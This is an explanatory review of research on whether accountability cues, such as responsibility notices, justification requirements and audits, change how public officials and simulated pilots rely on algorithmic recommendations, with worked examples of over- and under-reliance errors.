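# Do accountability cues change how public officials use algorithmic recommendations?

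## What accountability cues are and what they might change

Many public agencies give their staff algorithmic recommendations. A computer program scores a benefit claim, a tax return or a defendant's risk of reoffending, and an official then decides what to do. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office might open a claim for housing support and see a fraud score of 82 out of 100, with a recommendation to suspend payment. A line of text under the score tells her that it is advisory and that the decision is hers. She can spend twenty minutes going through the bank statements in the file, or accept the recommendation with one click.

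The line under the score is an *accountability cue*, a message or arrangement from which a decision-maker learns that she will have to answer for a decision. Agencies usually add such cues because they worry about *automation bias*, the tendency to use a tool's output in place of one's own checking. In some places, legal duties of human oversight are another reason. The agency hopes that the caseworker will open the file, but she might open it and accept the recommendation regardless, start rejecting recommendations, including sound ones, or stop noticing the line after a week. A cue can therefore improve what officials do on one measure and worsen it on another.

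### Responsibility and accountability

English speakers often use "responsible" and "accountable" as synonyms, and Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, points out that French, German, Spanish and several other languages have no separate word for "accountable". Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a thesis on people who work with automated systems, defines a responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain oneself to others. A caseworker has a responsibility to decide claims correctly even if nobody ever looks at her work, but she is accountable only if somebody might look at it.

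Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an explanation, such as a superior, a court, or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and she may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a damaged reputation. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only supplying information.

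By this standard, the line on the caseworker's screen is a rather thin form of accountability, because it assigns her an obligation but mentions no forum. She may infer that her manager will come to her desk if the claim goes wrong, but she may not. However, *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research on how accountable people feel at work, notes that the audience is typically external but that researchers often treat responsibility as one component of accountability, so a person can also be her own judge. A conscientious caseworker might therefore respond to the line even if she expects no one else to judge her.

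An accountability cue works through what the official expects. The introductory chapter *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that account-giving basically happens after the fact, although people can anticipate it. When a caseworker reads a cue, nobody has yet asked her to explain her decision. The cue can therefore affect that decision only through her *felt accountability*, which is how far she believes she will have to answer for it. Hall and colleagues describe this as a state of mind, distinct from the formal arrangements around a person. Two caseworkers can read the same cue and feel accountable to different degrees if one remembers a colleague's disciplinary hearing and the other has never heard of anyone facing one.

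### Four kinds of cue

A *responsibility notice*, such as the line on the caseworker's screen, is a written or spoken reminder that the decision is the user's, not the tool's. These notices cost the agency almost nothing, which probably explains much of their appeal.

A *justification requirement* is a duty, or the announced prospect, of explaining a decision to someone. The agency might add a text box where the caseworker must record her reasons, or warn her that a supervisor will ask for them. A text box that nobody reads makes her write but doesn't create much of a forum. The requirement may cover every decision or only an *override*, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, and these two versions place different demands on her time.

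An *audit notice* is an announcement that decisions will or may be reviewed afterwards. Bovens lists auditors and inspectors among his forums, but adds that many such bodies can expose a failure and must leave others to act on it. A caseworker may therefore fear her manager's reaction to an audit more than she fears the auditor. According to Hall and colleagues, an evaluation need not occur, as long as the person thinks it could. An agency that reviews one claim in fifty can thus put all fifty under the same notice, though the notice may lose its effect once staff learn how rare reviews are.

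*Named accountability* is the recorded assignment of a decision or a system to an identified official. It responds to what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. A decision based on a fraud score, for example, involves the supplier who built the model, the analyst who chose the threshold above which a claim counts as suspicious, the manager who set the number of claims per day, and the caseworker who entered the decision. Recording a name in a register settles in advance whom to ask, but the named person may not have contributed most to the outcome. Bovens regards it as fairest to judge officials by their actual contribution, whereas a register identifies them by formal position. The official listed as the owner of the scoring system may have had no part in setting the threshold.

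Agencies can combine these cues. A caseworker might sign her name under a list of reasons that an auditor may read. She would then face three kinds of cue at once, and if her behaviour changed, it would be unclear which of them caused the change.

### Following the rules and following the tool

*Adherence to the recommendation* is the share of cases in which the user does what the tool recommends, whether or not the tool is right. *Policy compliance* is doing what the governing rules require. The two are easy to confuse because managers may describe either as using the system properly.

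How compliance with an agency's rule relates to adherence to the tool's recommendations depends on the rule. If a caseworker must open the file before she suspends a payment, she can comply and still accept every recommendation. She would break the rule if she overrode the tool and suspended a payment on a hunch, without opening the file. If she must follow any score above 80, complying means adhering for those claims, even when the score is wrong. Other rules let her depart from the recommendation as long as she writes down why. Compliance then depends on the written reason and can't be judged from the number of overrides.

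If an agency introduces a responsibility notice and officials then open more files, compliance with its checking rule has gone up. That may be valuable in itself, since claimants have some interest in having a person look at their papers. But the increase in opened files is not yet evidence that fewer claimants received the wrong decision.

### Two kinds of error

An *over-reliance error* is following a recommendation that was wrong, and an *under-reliance error* is rejecting one that was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, makes the same distinction.

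Over-reliance also includes failing to act because the tool raised no flag. If the caseworker suspends an honest claimant because the score was high, she makes a commission error. If she pays a forged claim because the tool didn't flag it, she makes an omission error. This distinction comes from research with flight simulators. Omission errors are easy to undercount because an agency that re-examines only flagged claims will never find the forged ones its tool missed.

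Any case-management system can record adherence, or how often officials agree with the tool, but Raees and Papangelis argue that agreement does not show when the user was correct or how the advice influenced her. The following invented example, in which all the numbers are made up, shows how badly relying on adherence alone can mislead.

Suppose an official decides 1,000 cases with a tool that is right in 900 of them. Before her agency introduces a cue, she follows 85 of the 100 wrong recommendations and rejects 45 of the 900 right ones. After the cue, she follows 75 of the wrong ones and rejects 90 of the right ones. The last column of the table shows another hypothetical reaction to the cue that would produce the same adherence.

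| | Before the cue | After the cue | Another possible reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 100) | 85 | 75 | 30 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 900) | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| All errors (of 1,000) | 130 | 165 | 75 |
| Adherence to the recommendation | 94.0% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

In the middle column, her total errors rise from 130 to 165, yet her agency would probably be pleased. Adherence falls from 94.0% to 88.5%, so she no longer seems to rubber-stamp the tool. Over-reliance errors fall too, and she may well be opening more files. In the last column, adherence falls by the same amount but total errors drop to 75, so nobody could tell the two outcomes apart using the adherence figure alone.

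The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the tool is right, *a* the rate at which the official follows wrong recommendations, and *r* the rate at which she rejects right ones. Then:

- share of cases decided wrongly = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pr*
- adherence = (1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *r*)

Adherence drops when *a* falls or *r* rises, but a fall in *a* reduces the number of errors, while a rise in *r* increases it. When *p* is 0.9, right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones, so a rise of one percentage point in *r* adds as many errors as a fall of nine points in *a* prevents. In the example, the cue lowers *a* by ten points, which prevents 10 errors, and raises *r* by five points, which adds 45.

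She made 60 overrides before the cue, of which 15 were correct, and 115 after it, of which 25 were correct. Had she accepted every recommendation, she would have made 100 errors, fewer than in either period, though she would have broken any rule requiring her to open the files. Overriding a tool that is usually right reduces errors only if she can pick out the cases where it is wrong. A cue that makes her more willing to disagree, but no better at spotting those cases, will lead to more errors.

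Adding the two errors together treats them as equally bad, and they may not be. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is the more serious failure for community health workers who consult a chatbot, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. In the invented example, the cue removes 10 over-reliance errors and adds 45 under-reliance errors, so it would be worth having if an over-reliance error did more than 4.5 times the harm of an under-reliance error.

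The health workers' asymmetry does not fully apply to a benefits office, where an official may leave an honest family without income either by following a wrong recommendation to suspend payment or by rejecting a correct recommendation to pay. The harm depends as much on what the tool recommended as on whether the official relied on it too much or too little. An agency that wants to weigh the errors needs separate counts for recommendations to suspend and recommendations to pay.

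Readers can weigh over-reliance against under-reliance only if a study reports both kinds of error. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that appropriate reliance requires both relying on helpful advice and declining unhelpful advice. If over-reliance errors fall after a cue, readers still need to know how many more correct recommendations officials reject before they can judge whether the cue helped.

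### What an ideal test would do

An ideal test would use serving officials and the kind of case they normally decide. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments, but warns that their findings do not always apply directly to public administration. Research on reliance has a similar limitation, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, who don't have a caseworker's experience or a caseworker's career at stake.

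Researchers would randomly assign officials, or whole offices, to receive one of the four kinds of cue or no cue. They would not randomise individual cases, because a caseworker who reads an audit notice on one case will still remember it on the next.

The experimenters would also control whether each recommendation is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests deliberately making the AI's advice better or worse than the person's own answer. A planted error in a live claim could leave someone unable to pay their rent, so closed files would be safer, provided that investigators who never saw the score had established the correct decision. The proportion of wrong recommendations is hard to choose. If one in ten is wrong, 1,000 cases give only 100 chances to observe over-reliance, but if half are wrong, officials would soon notice that the tool is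 useless and stop relying on it.

To learn what the advice changed, researchers need to know what the official would have decided without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that compares a person's initial decision with her final one. It counts over-reliance only when she was right at first and switched to wrong advice, so it leaves out the caseworker who would have made the same mistake alone. But asking for a decision before showing the advice changes the task and might itself encourage checking. A comparison group that decides the same files without advice would avoid this, though it would require a larger study.

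The test would measure both kinds of error, adherence, time per case, and compliance with whatever the rule demands. Researchers could check compliance from the log of opened files and recorded reasons. Time per case matters because a longer review of one claim keeps other claimants waiting. Officials would also report how accountable they felt, so that researchers could distinguish a cue that had no effect on decisions from one that nobody believed. Wilkins proposes asking people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how prepared they are to justify their decisions to an interviewer. That would help, but people can be well prepared to justify a decision without expecting to be asked, so a second item should measure that expectation. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of making people accountable last. The test would therefore have to run for months, long enough for officials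 to learn whether anyone actually asks them to justify their decisions.

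## Why a cue could reduce errors or only move them

An official who expects to answer for her decisions has a reason to avoid mistakes. She can examine each case more closely, which helps her tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Or she can change how much doubt she needs before overriding the tool. If she needs less doubt, for example, she will accept fewer wrong recommendations but override more right ones.

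Tetlock and Mellers draw this distinction for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. They imagine three forecasters who judge whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. All three read the evidence equally well but need different amounts of it before raising the alarm. The most anxious forecaster therefore misses few weapons programmes but accuses many innocent countries. Under pressure to get things right, the forecasters might learn to read the evidence better, or a relaxed forecaster might only start raising the alarm on less evidence. When the evidence is ambiguous, pressure will not prevent errors, though it may change which errors they make.

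### When accountability makes people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability weakens people's biases, strengthens them or makes no difference. People are most likely to think carefully if they learn before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience, don't know its views, and expect it to judge how they decided rather than the outcome. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people must respect the audience and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

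When these conditions fail, people tend to respond in less useful ways. Those who know what their audience wants can simply supply it, and those who have already committed themselves may put their effort into defending what they did. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested these reactions in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their opinions on capital punishment, a nuclear freeze, affirmative action and university tuition. They promised some participants anonymity and told the others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded discussion. Within the second group, some learned that the other participant was liberal, some that the participant was conservative, and some learned nothing about the participant's views. Everyone also wrote down their thoughts, either before or after marking their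 opinions on a scale.

Coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant seeing only one side of an issue. Expecting a discussion with an audience of unknown views made participants' thinking more complex if they wrote before committing themselves, with an average score of 2.05 compared with 1.56 under anonymity. It made their thinking simpler if they wrote afterwards, with an average of 1.39 compared with 1.64.

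Participants also conformed to their expected audience. Among those who wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions, anonymous participants averaged 4.80 on a seven-point scale of liberalism, those expecting a liberal partner averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative partner averaged 4.37. Participants who marked their opinions first did not shift this way. Tetlock and his co-authors concluded that people were working out how their audience saw the issue rather than agreeing automatically. Extra time to think may therefore not stop an official from telling her manager what he wants to hear.

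The experiment differs from benefits work in that opinions on capital punishment have no correct answer, so more complex thoughts do not necessarily mean fewer errors. Even 2.05 is a low score on a scale that runs to 7. The design is still relevant to drafting a justification requirement, because the participants who wrote their thoughts last had also known from the start that they would have to justify themselves. Warning a caseworker in advance may therefore not be enough if the screen asks for her reasons only after she has clicked "suspend", when she already has a decision to defend.

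Her beliefs about her audience matter as much. If her manager has praised the fraud score for saving money, she knows he will most easily accept a decision that matches it, so being accountable to him will make her more likely to follow the score. If newspapers have just exposed an office that followed its software blindly, he may prefer some overrides. The same notice could therefore raise adherence in one office and lower it in another.

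*Do the Right Thing* provides some evidence of this from a simulated meeting about advertising copy among staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it wasn't the most accurate. The study involved no algorithm, and a simulated meeting carries no real consequences, but the participants did have professional habits and loyalties.

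Closer examination can also cause errors. Tetlock and Mellers write that one harmful effect of accountability is that people become more easily distracted by nearly irrelevant information. A caseworker who reads every line of a bank statement may discover that a payslip was forged, but she may also start to distrust a claimant because he bought expensive shoes.

### Process and outcome

Under *process accountability*, people answer for how they made a decision, and under *outcome accountability* they answer for its result. A process reviewer would ask the caseworker whether she opened the file and compared the payslips with the bank statements, while an outcome reviewer would ask whether the claim she suspended was fraudulent.

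*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory research tends to favour holding people accountable for their methods rather than their results. One explanation is that people who answer for their methods feel safe as long as the methods are defensible, while people who answer for results become stressed and think more rigidly. Another is that people learn what to attend to when they are asked about their process, but not when they are told to be accurate.

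The advantage of process accountability depends on the task, though. In three studies, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgement relative to outcome accountability when the task was fairly simple and each piece of information contributed separately. They did not find this advantage in more complex tasks, where the pieces have to be interpreted together. Assessing benefit claims probably involves both kinds of task. A missing signature counts against any claim, but the meaning of a large cash deposit depends on whether the claimant is a salaried clerk or a market trader.

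*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports an even weaker effect. In two experiments, having to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials changed neither participants' accuracy nor their strategies, and only made them less confident on those trials. If officials reacted the same way, a justification requirement might well reduce overrides, because an official who is less confident in her own reading of a file has less reason to prefer it to the tool's. Neither experiment included a tool, so this is a guess.

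Patil and her co-authors also doubt that the laboratory benefits will carry over to real organisations. Participants in most experiments did not know which procedures their evaluators thought good, so they had to find an approach that almost anyone would accept. Officials usually know what their evaluators favour, and a caseworker whose office has a checklist can satisfy process accountability by completing it, even if the checklist is poor. Tone may matter as well. Patil and her colleagues point out that changing a word or two turns "we ask that you explain" into "you will be required to explain", and that people react badly to controls that imply they are lazy or incompetent. Agencies rarely test such wording before displaying it to officials.

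Outcome accountability avoids the empty checklist, but it works only if the overseer can recognise a good outcome. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes situations in which a rational but poorly informed overseer rewards bad actions, so stronger accountability makes the agent behave worse. Suppose a manager hears about every forged claim his office pays but seldom hears from honest claimants whose payments it stopped. His staff can please him by suspending too many claims, and if he holds them more strictly accountable, they will suspend even more.

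### A simple model of the decision to override

The following model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It assumes that the official wants to minimize the blame she expects. Let *q* be her estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. Let *b_F* be the blame she expects for an error made by following the tool, and *b_O* the blame for an error made by overriding it.

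If she follows the recommendation, her expected blame is *q* × *b_F*. If she overrides it, her expected blame is (1 − *q*) × *b_O*. She therefore overrides when

*q* > *b_O* / (*b_O* + *b_F*)

With equal blame for both errors, the threshold is 0.5, so she overrides whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. If she expects three times as much blame for a mistaken override, it rises to 0.75. (Whether observers really do blame officials in this lopsided way is an empirical matter.)

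A cue can also add a burden to a choice, whether or not that choice proves to be an error. Suppose both kinds of blame equal 1, and the caseworker must write out her reasons whenever she overrides the tool, a burden of 0.2 in time and trouble. Her threshold for overriding rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the agency instead publishes how often each official agrees with the tool, and looking like a rubber stamp is a burden of 0.2 each time she follows it, the threshold falls to 0.4.

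Suppose she decides 1,000 cases. She puts the chance that the recommendation is wrong at 5% in 900 cases, 45% in 60, 55% in 20 and 85% in 20. If her estimates are accurate, 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong.

| Threshold for overriding | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| 0.6 or 0.75 | 83 | 3 | 86 |

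When the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, she follows 27 fewer wrong recommendations but rejects 33 more right ones. She has not become better at judging claims. At every threshold in the table, she also follows the 45 wrong recommendations among the 900 cases that gave her no particular reason for doubt, because she could find those only by checking.

Now suppose that a cue doubles both kinds of blame. The threshold for overriding stays the same, because the 2s cancel. This is true even if the two kinds of blame were unequal to begin with, so an official who needed to be 75% sure before overriding will still need to be 75% sure. But doubling the blame gives her more reason to check. Suppose that going through the file would settle whether the recommendation is right, and that she minds the effort as much as 0.15 units of blame. If *q* is 0.1 and both kinds of blame are 1, her expected blame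 from following without checking is 0.1, so she doesn't check. Once the blame doubles, her expected blame is 0.2, which is more than 0.15, so she checks.

A cue could reduce errors overall in this way, but the effect is easily lost. If a check finds fewer than three in four of the wrong recommendations, it isn't worth the effort to her even after blame doubles. It also isn't worth the effort in the 900 routine cases, where *q* is 0.05 and blame would have to more than triple before she opened the file. The more reliable the tool is, the harder it is to make checking it in anyone's self-interest.

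Requiring written reasons only for overrides slightly weakens an official's incentive to check recommendations, even if the agency intended the requirement to encourage reflection. At the original level of blame, a perfect check when *q* is 0.1 would save her 0.1. If each error she finds also requires writing that she counts as a loss of 0.2, the check saves her only 0.08.

### When the recommendation itself changes what is at stake

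*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a formal model of a similar problem. Its main example is a judge who must release or jail a defendant after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The judge has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, and the algorithm draws on a large database that the judge has never seen.

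Let *c_I* be the loss from jailing a defendant who would have caused no trouble, and *c_II* the loss from releasing one who causes trouble by committing a crime or failing to appear. A judge who cares only about these losses releases the defendant if the probability of trouble is at most *c_I* / (*c_I* + *c_II*). McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal loss, Δ, which the judge suffers if she releases a defendant the algorithm recommended jailing and he causes trouble. When the algorithm recommends jail, her threshold for release falls to *c_I* / (*c_I* + *c_II* + Δ).

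For example, if both costs are 1 and there is no extra loss, she releases defendants whose probability of trouble is at most 0.5. If Δ is 2, she overrides a recommendation to jail only when that probability is at most 0.25. She must then be at least 75% sure the recommendation is wrong, like the caseworker who expects three times as much blame for a mistaken override.

The formal model separates two effects that adherence figures combine. A recommendation improves the judge's decisions by giving her information, but it also distorts them by making disagreement more dangerous for her. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, for a given set of recommendations, a larger extra loss never lowers adherence and never improves the outcomes that the algorithm's designer cares about. A recommendation can even be worse than none if the tool is poor, the judge is well informed and the extra loss is very large,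 because she will then set aside her own better information and follow the tool, even though she is free to ignore it.

The distortion is greatest in hard cases. A judge who is certain of the right answer can ignore Δ, because she suffers it only if she is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat burden on every override, including correct ones, which may deter even a judge who is certain the recommendation is wrong. In the caseworker's model with equal blame of 1, this happens once the burden of writing up an override exceeds the blame for an error. Long override forms could therefore stop officials from correcting errors they are sure of, which blame for bad overrides would not do.

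McLaughlin and Spiess expect the pressure to be uneven. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people can see the mistake, but nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Judges therefore have more to fear from overriding a recommendation to jail than from overriding a recommendation to release. In a benefits office, the more visible error could be wrongly stopping payments, since an honest family can complain when that happens but nobody complains when the office pays a forged claim.

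Abolishing reviews of overrides may not remove the distortion, because the same behaviour can arise without a reviewer if people treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more keenly than gains. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, an error made against the recommendation feels twice as bad as the same error made in agreement with it. McLaughlin and Spiess relate their model to several empirical studies, including Albright's work on bail judges in Kentucky, but they do not test it on decision-makers.

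McLaughlin and Spiess's proof that outcomes get worse depends on two assumptions that an agency should check before applying it. First, the judge's information is fixed, so she cannot respond to a higher penalty by studying the case for longer. The result is therefore not evidence against a cue that gets officials to open files. Second, the judge and the designer agree on how bad each error is. If a judge is too ready to release defendants by the designer's standards, pressure to follow the tool may improve her decisions, as McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge.

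They suggest changing the tool as well as the penalties. A tool that makes no recommendation when it is least certain gives the judge less information than one that always shows a risk score, but it lets her use her own knowledge without appearing to go against a recommendation. For a caseworker, this might mean that claims with middling scores arrive without a recommendation, which could help more with those claims than another line of text about responsibility.

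### Telling a symmetric cue from a one-sided one

A cue is symmetric if it proportionally raises the blame an official expects for following a wrong recommendation and for overriding a correct one by the same amount, and adds no work to either choice. It is one-sided if it adds expected blame or work only to following, or only to overriding. A cue's wording doesn't determine which kind it is. "You are responsible for this decision" mentions neither error, but a caseworker who has seen colleagues disciplined only for overrides may read it as a warning against overriding. Researchers should ask officials separately how much trouble they expect from each error.

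The models lead to different predictions for four cues. Routine cases are those in which the official would otherwise follow the tool without checking.

| Cue | Checking in routine cases | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blame for both errors, in proportion | More | Fewer | The same or fewer |
| More blame for errors made by following | More | Fewer | More |
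| More blame for errors made by overriding | No change | More | Fewer |
| Written reasons required for overrides only | Less | More | Fewer |

These are tendencies, and a cue too weak to make checking worthwhile may change nothing. The top two rows are the easiest to confuse because in both, officials open more files and follow fewer wrong recommendations. A study that measured only those outcomes could not distinguish them. They differ in cases that remain doubtful after officials read the file, where extra blame for following a recommendation leads officials to reject more correct ones.

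Researchers could also withhold the file, so that officials saw only the recommendation and a short summary and had nothing further to check. A symmetric cue should then leave their overrides roughly unchanged, while a one-sided cue would still change how often they overrode the tool.

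## Laboratory experiments with automated monitoring aids

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied automation bias in simulated cockpits and tried accountability as a remedy. Heers, Marchioro and colleagues (1994) published a one-page report, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*, and experiments with students and commercial pilots followed. A simulated cockpit suits the question because the experimenters program the aid's failures and so know exactly when it is wrong. An agency reviewing old benefit claims often doesn't know which recommendations were wrong.

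### The simulated flight task

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The screen had four parts. In one, students used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. In another, a square moved across a map, and students had to press the matching button whenever it passed a red or blue triangle. A third part showed gauges. If one gauge entered its red zone, students had ten seconds to press its button, but if three entered their red zones together, students had to press a reset button instead.

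The fourth part was for an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. Half the students flew with the aid and half without it. Those with the aid learned beforehand that it could miss events or give faulty recommendations, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

The aid handled 88 of the 100 events in the flights correctly. It gave no message for six events, so a student who relied on it would make an omission error. For another six, it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, so a student who obeyed it would make a commission error. The table shows the average results.

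| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses where the aid was right (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed where the aid gave no message (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed (of 6) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Unaided students noticed nearly all of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while aided students missed about 40% of them. Aided students also followed about two-thirds of the aid's six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one student followed none.

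Even so, the aid helped overall. With it, students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. A cue that made students ignore the aid would therefore have lowered their total number of correct responses. A good cue would recover the six lost responses and keep the eleven gained.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they did not think it was infallible when they followed it. If a caseworker also believes that a fraud score can be wrong, she will learn nothing new from a line on her screen saying so.

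Skitka also asked the aided students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Students who agreed more strongly made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This suggests that handing responsibility back to people might reduce errors. But the students answered after the flights, so those who had followed the aid throughout may have been describing what they did. Commission errors also correlated, at 0.59, with the belief that the aid made responses more accurate, which has nothing to do with responsibility.

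### Prompts, training and a second person

Skitka's second experiment compared several possible remedies. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the controls while the co-pilot watched for events and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

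The crews received one of three kinds of training. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and a second group that they had to. They told the third group that they had to check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

The prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error. Crews who learned about the errors followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 for crews who learned only that they could check and 3.31 for those who learned that they must check. No remedy significantly changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

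The "verify" prompt resembled a responsibility notice in that it appeared beside the recommendation and looked the same whether the recommendation was right or wrong. It was not an accountability cue, however, because nobody told the students that they would have to answer to anyone. Its failure gives agencies a reason to doubt that a fixed line of text will work, but the result is not decisive. The experiment could easily have missed a reduction of half an error per crew, because 48 crews saw the prompt, 48 did not, and results varied widely between crews.

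Requiring students to check the directives also had little effect by itself, though they may have followed the rule. Skitka distinguishes people who never look at the other information from people who see it but discount it in favour of the aid. In a benefits office, a log of opened files could be used to identify caseworkers who never look at the bank statements, but not those who check them as required and still believe the score over them.

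Omission errors are harder to prevent with a message attached to a recommendation, such as "Verify", because the message does not appear when the aid announces nothing. Similarly, a caseworker sees no warning under a fraud flag if the tool has not flagged the claim. To prevent omission errors, a cue would have to change how she treats claims that look routine.

Adding a second person did not help, although two people could in principle have caught more mistakes. One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that designers should therefore involve as few people as possible in a decision. Skitka's results don't support that recommendation, since single students did no better than pairs, but they suggest that an agency shouldn't assume a second official who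 signs off on a decision will catch the tool's mistakes, especially if that official has other work to do.

### Felt and imposed accountability among pilots

Two reports from the same research programme linked accountability with fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) drew on two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Those who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, in which participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

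These comparisons group people by whether they felt accountable, not by whether the researchers had made them accountable. The distinction mattered for the professional pilots, because the researchers' accountability demands had no significant effect on their performance. After the main comparison, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked more and made fewer errors.

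An invented example shows how this pattern could arise even if accountability had no effect. Suppose ten pilots are careful by habit and make one error each, and ten others are less careful and make three each, whatever anyone tells them. Eight of the careful pilots and two of the less careful ones say they felt accountable. The ten pilots who felt accountable then average 1.4 errors and the other ten average 2.6, even though telling the less careful pilots they were accountable would not reduce their errors.

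Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a pilot who has just double-checked the automation and caught a fault may conclude that she must have felt answerable for it. Researchers who compare groups only after seeing their planned comparison fail also have more chances to find a difference by luck.

Felt accountability may still help, despite these results. The pilots may have brought such a strong sense of accountability from their ordinary work, where they answer for passengers' lives, that a researcher's request added little. Or the request may have been unconvincing, in which case the experiment didn't test the effect of making pilots feel more accountable. Comparing felt accountability between the pilots who received the request and those who did not would help separate these explanations.

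The result for the imposed demand is more relevant to an agency, because managers can display a notice but cannot directly give anyone a sense of accountability. Like the pilots, serving officials may already have supervisors, complaints procedures and careers to think about.

The pilots' recollections raise a separate problem for justification requirements. When the pilots described how they made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected signals that had not been there. A caseworker asked to explain a suspension might likewise sincerely cite a discrepancy that she expected but never saw. An auditor should therefore compare her written reasons with the file.

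### An experiment in which imposed accountability helped

The best evidence in favour of a cue comes from an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). Participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-related errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Cummings reports that participants had to justify their strategies and outcomes, that omission and commission errors both fell, and that overall performance improved.

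The improvement in overall performance suggests that accountability did more than make participants distrust the aid. In Skitka's first experiment, students without an aid got fewer responses right than students with one, so accountable participants would probably have done worse overall if they had simply ignored the aid. They seem instead to have checked more, as the model of the override decision predicts when a cue raises the blame for both kinds of error.

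Cummings gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and her summaries can be imprecise. She writes that participants in a similar experiment "almost always" followed incorrect directives because 39 out of 40 made commission errors. Many more people make at least one such error than make them almost every time, as Skitka's average of 3.92 out of six shows.

The effect of accountability may also depend on what people are accountable for. People who answer for their overall performance or accuracy have a reason to catch the aid's mistakes, but a caseworker who answers mainly for the number of claims she closes has a reason to accept the aid's score without checking it. An agency should therefore not expect the same benefit from every form of accountability.

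### Two later experiments

In Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), 52 undergraduates tried to identify combatants in a simulation, using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, except among participants whom the researchers had made accountable. Shah and Bliss took this as a sign that accountability can reduce the harm from an unreliable aid.

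The result is encouraging, but a difference between two groups can disappear because one improves or because the other gets worse. Total identification errors also combine following wrong advice with rejecting right advice. An aid that is wrong in four cases out of ten also gives people a strong reason to check it. Under the simple model of blame and effort, accountability should affect checking most with such an aid, and less with one that is right in nine cases out of ten.

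Wilkins asked whether accountability would still work without an authority figure in the room. Forty participants played a 16-minute game in which they ran one hospital and a computer agent ran another. They could treat their own patients or lend the agent doctors, nurses and surgeons. During training, half learned that an expert would interview them about their strategies after the game. The others heard that a hard-drive failure was preventing the computer from recording data, and an unplugged drive lay beside it to make this believable.

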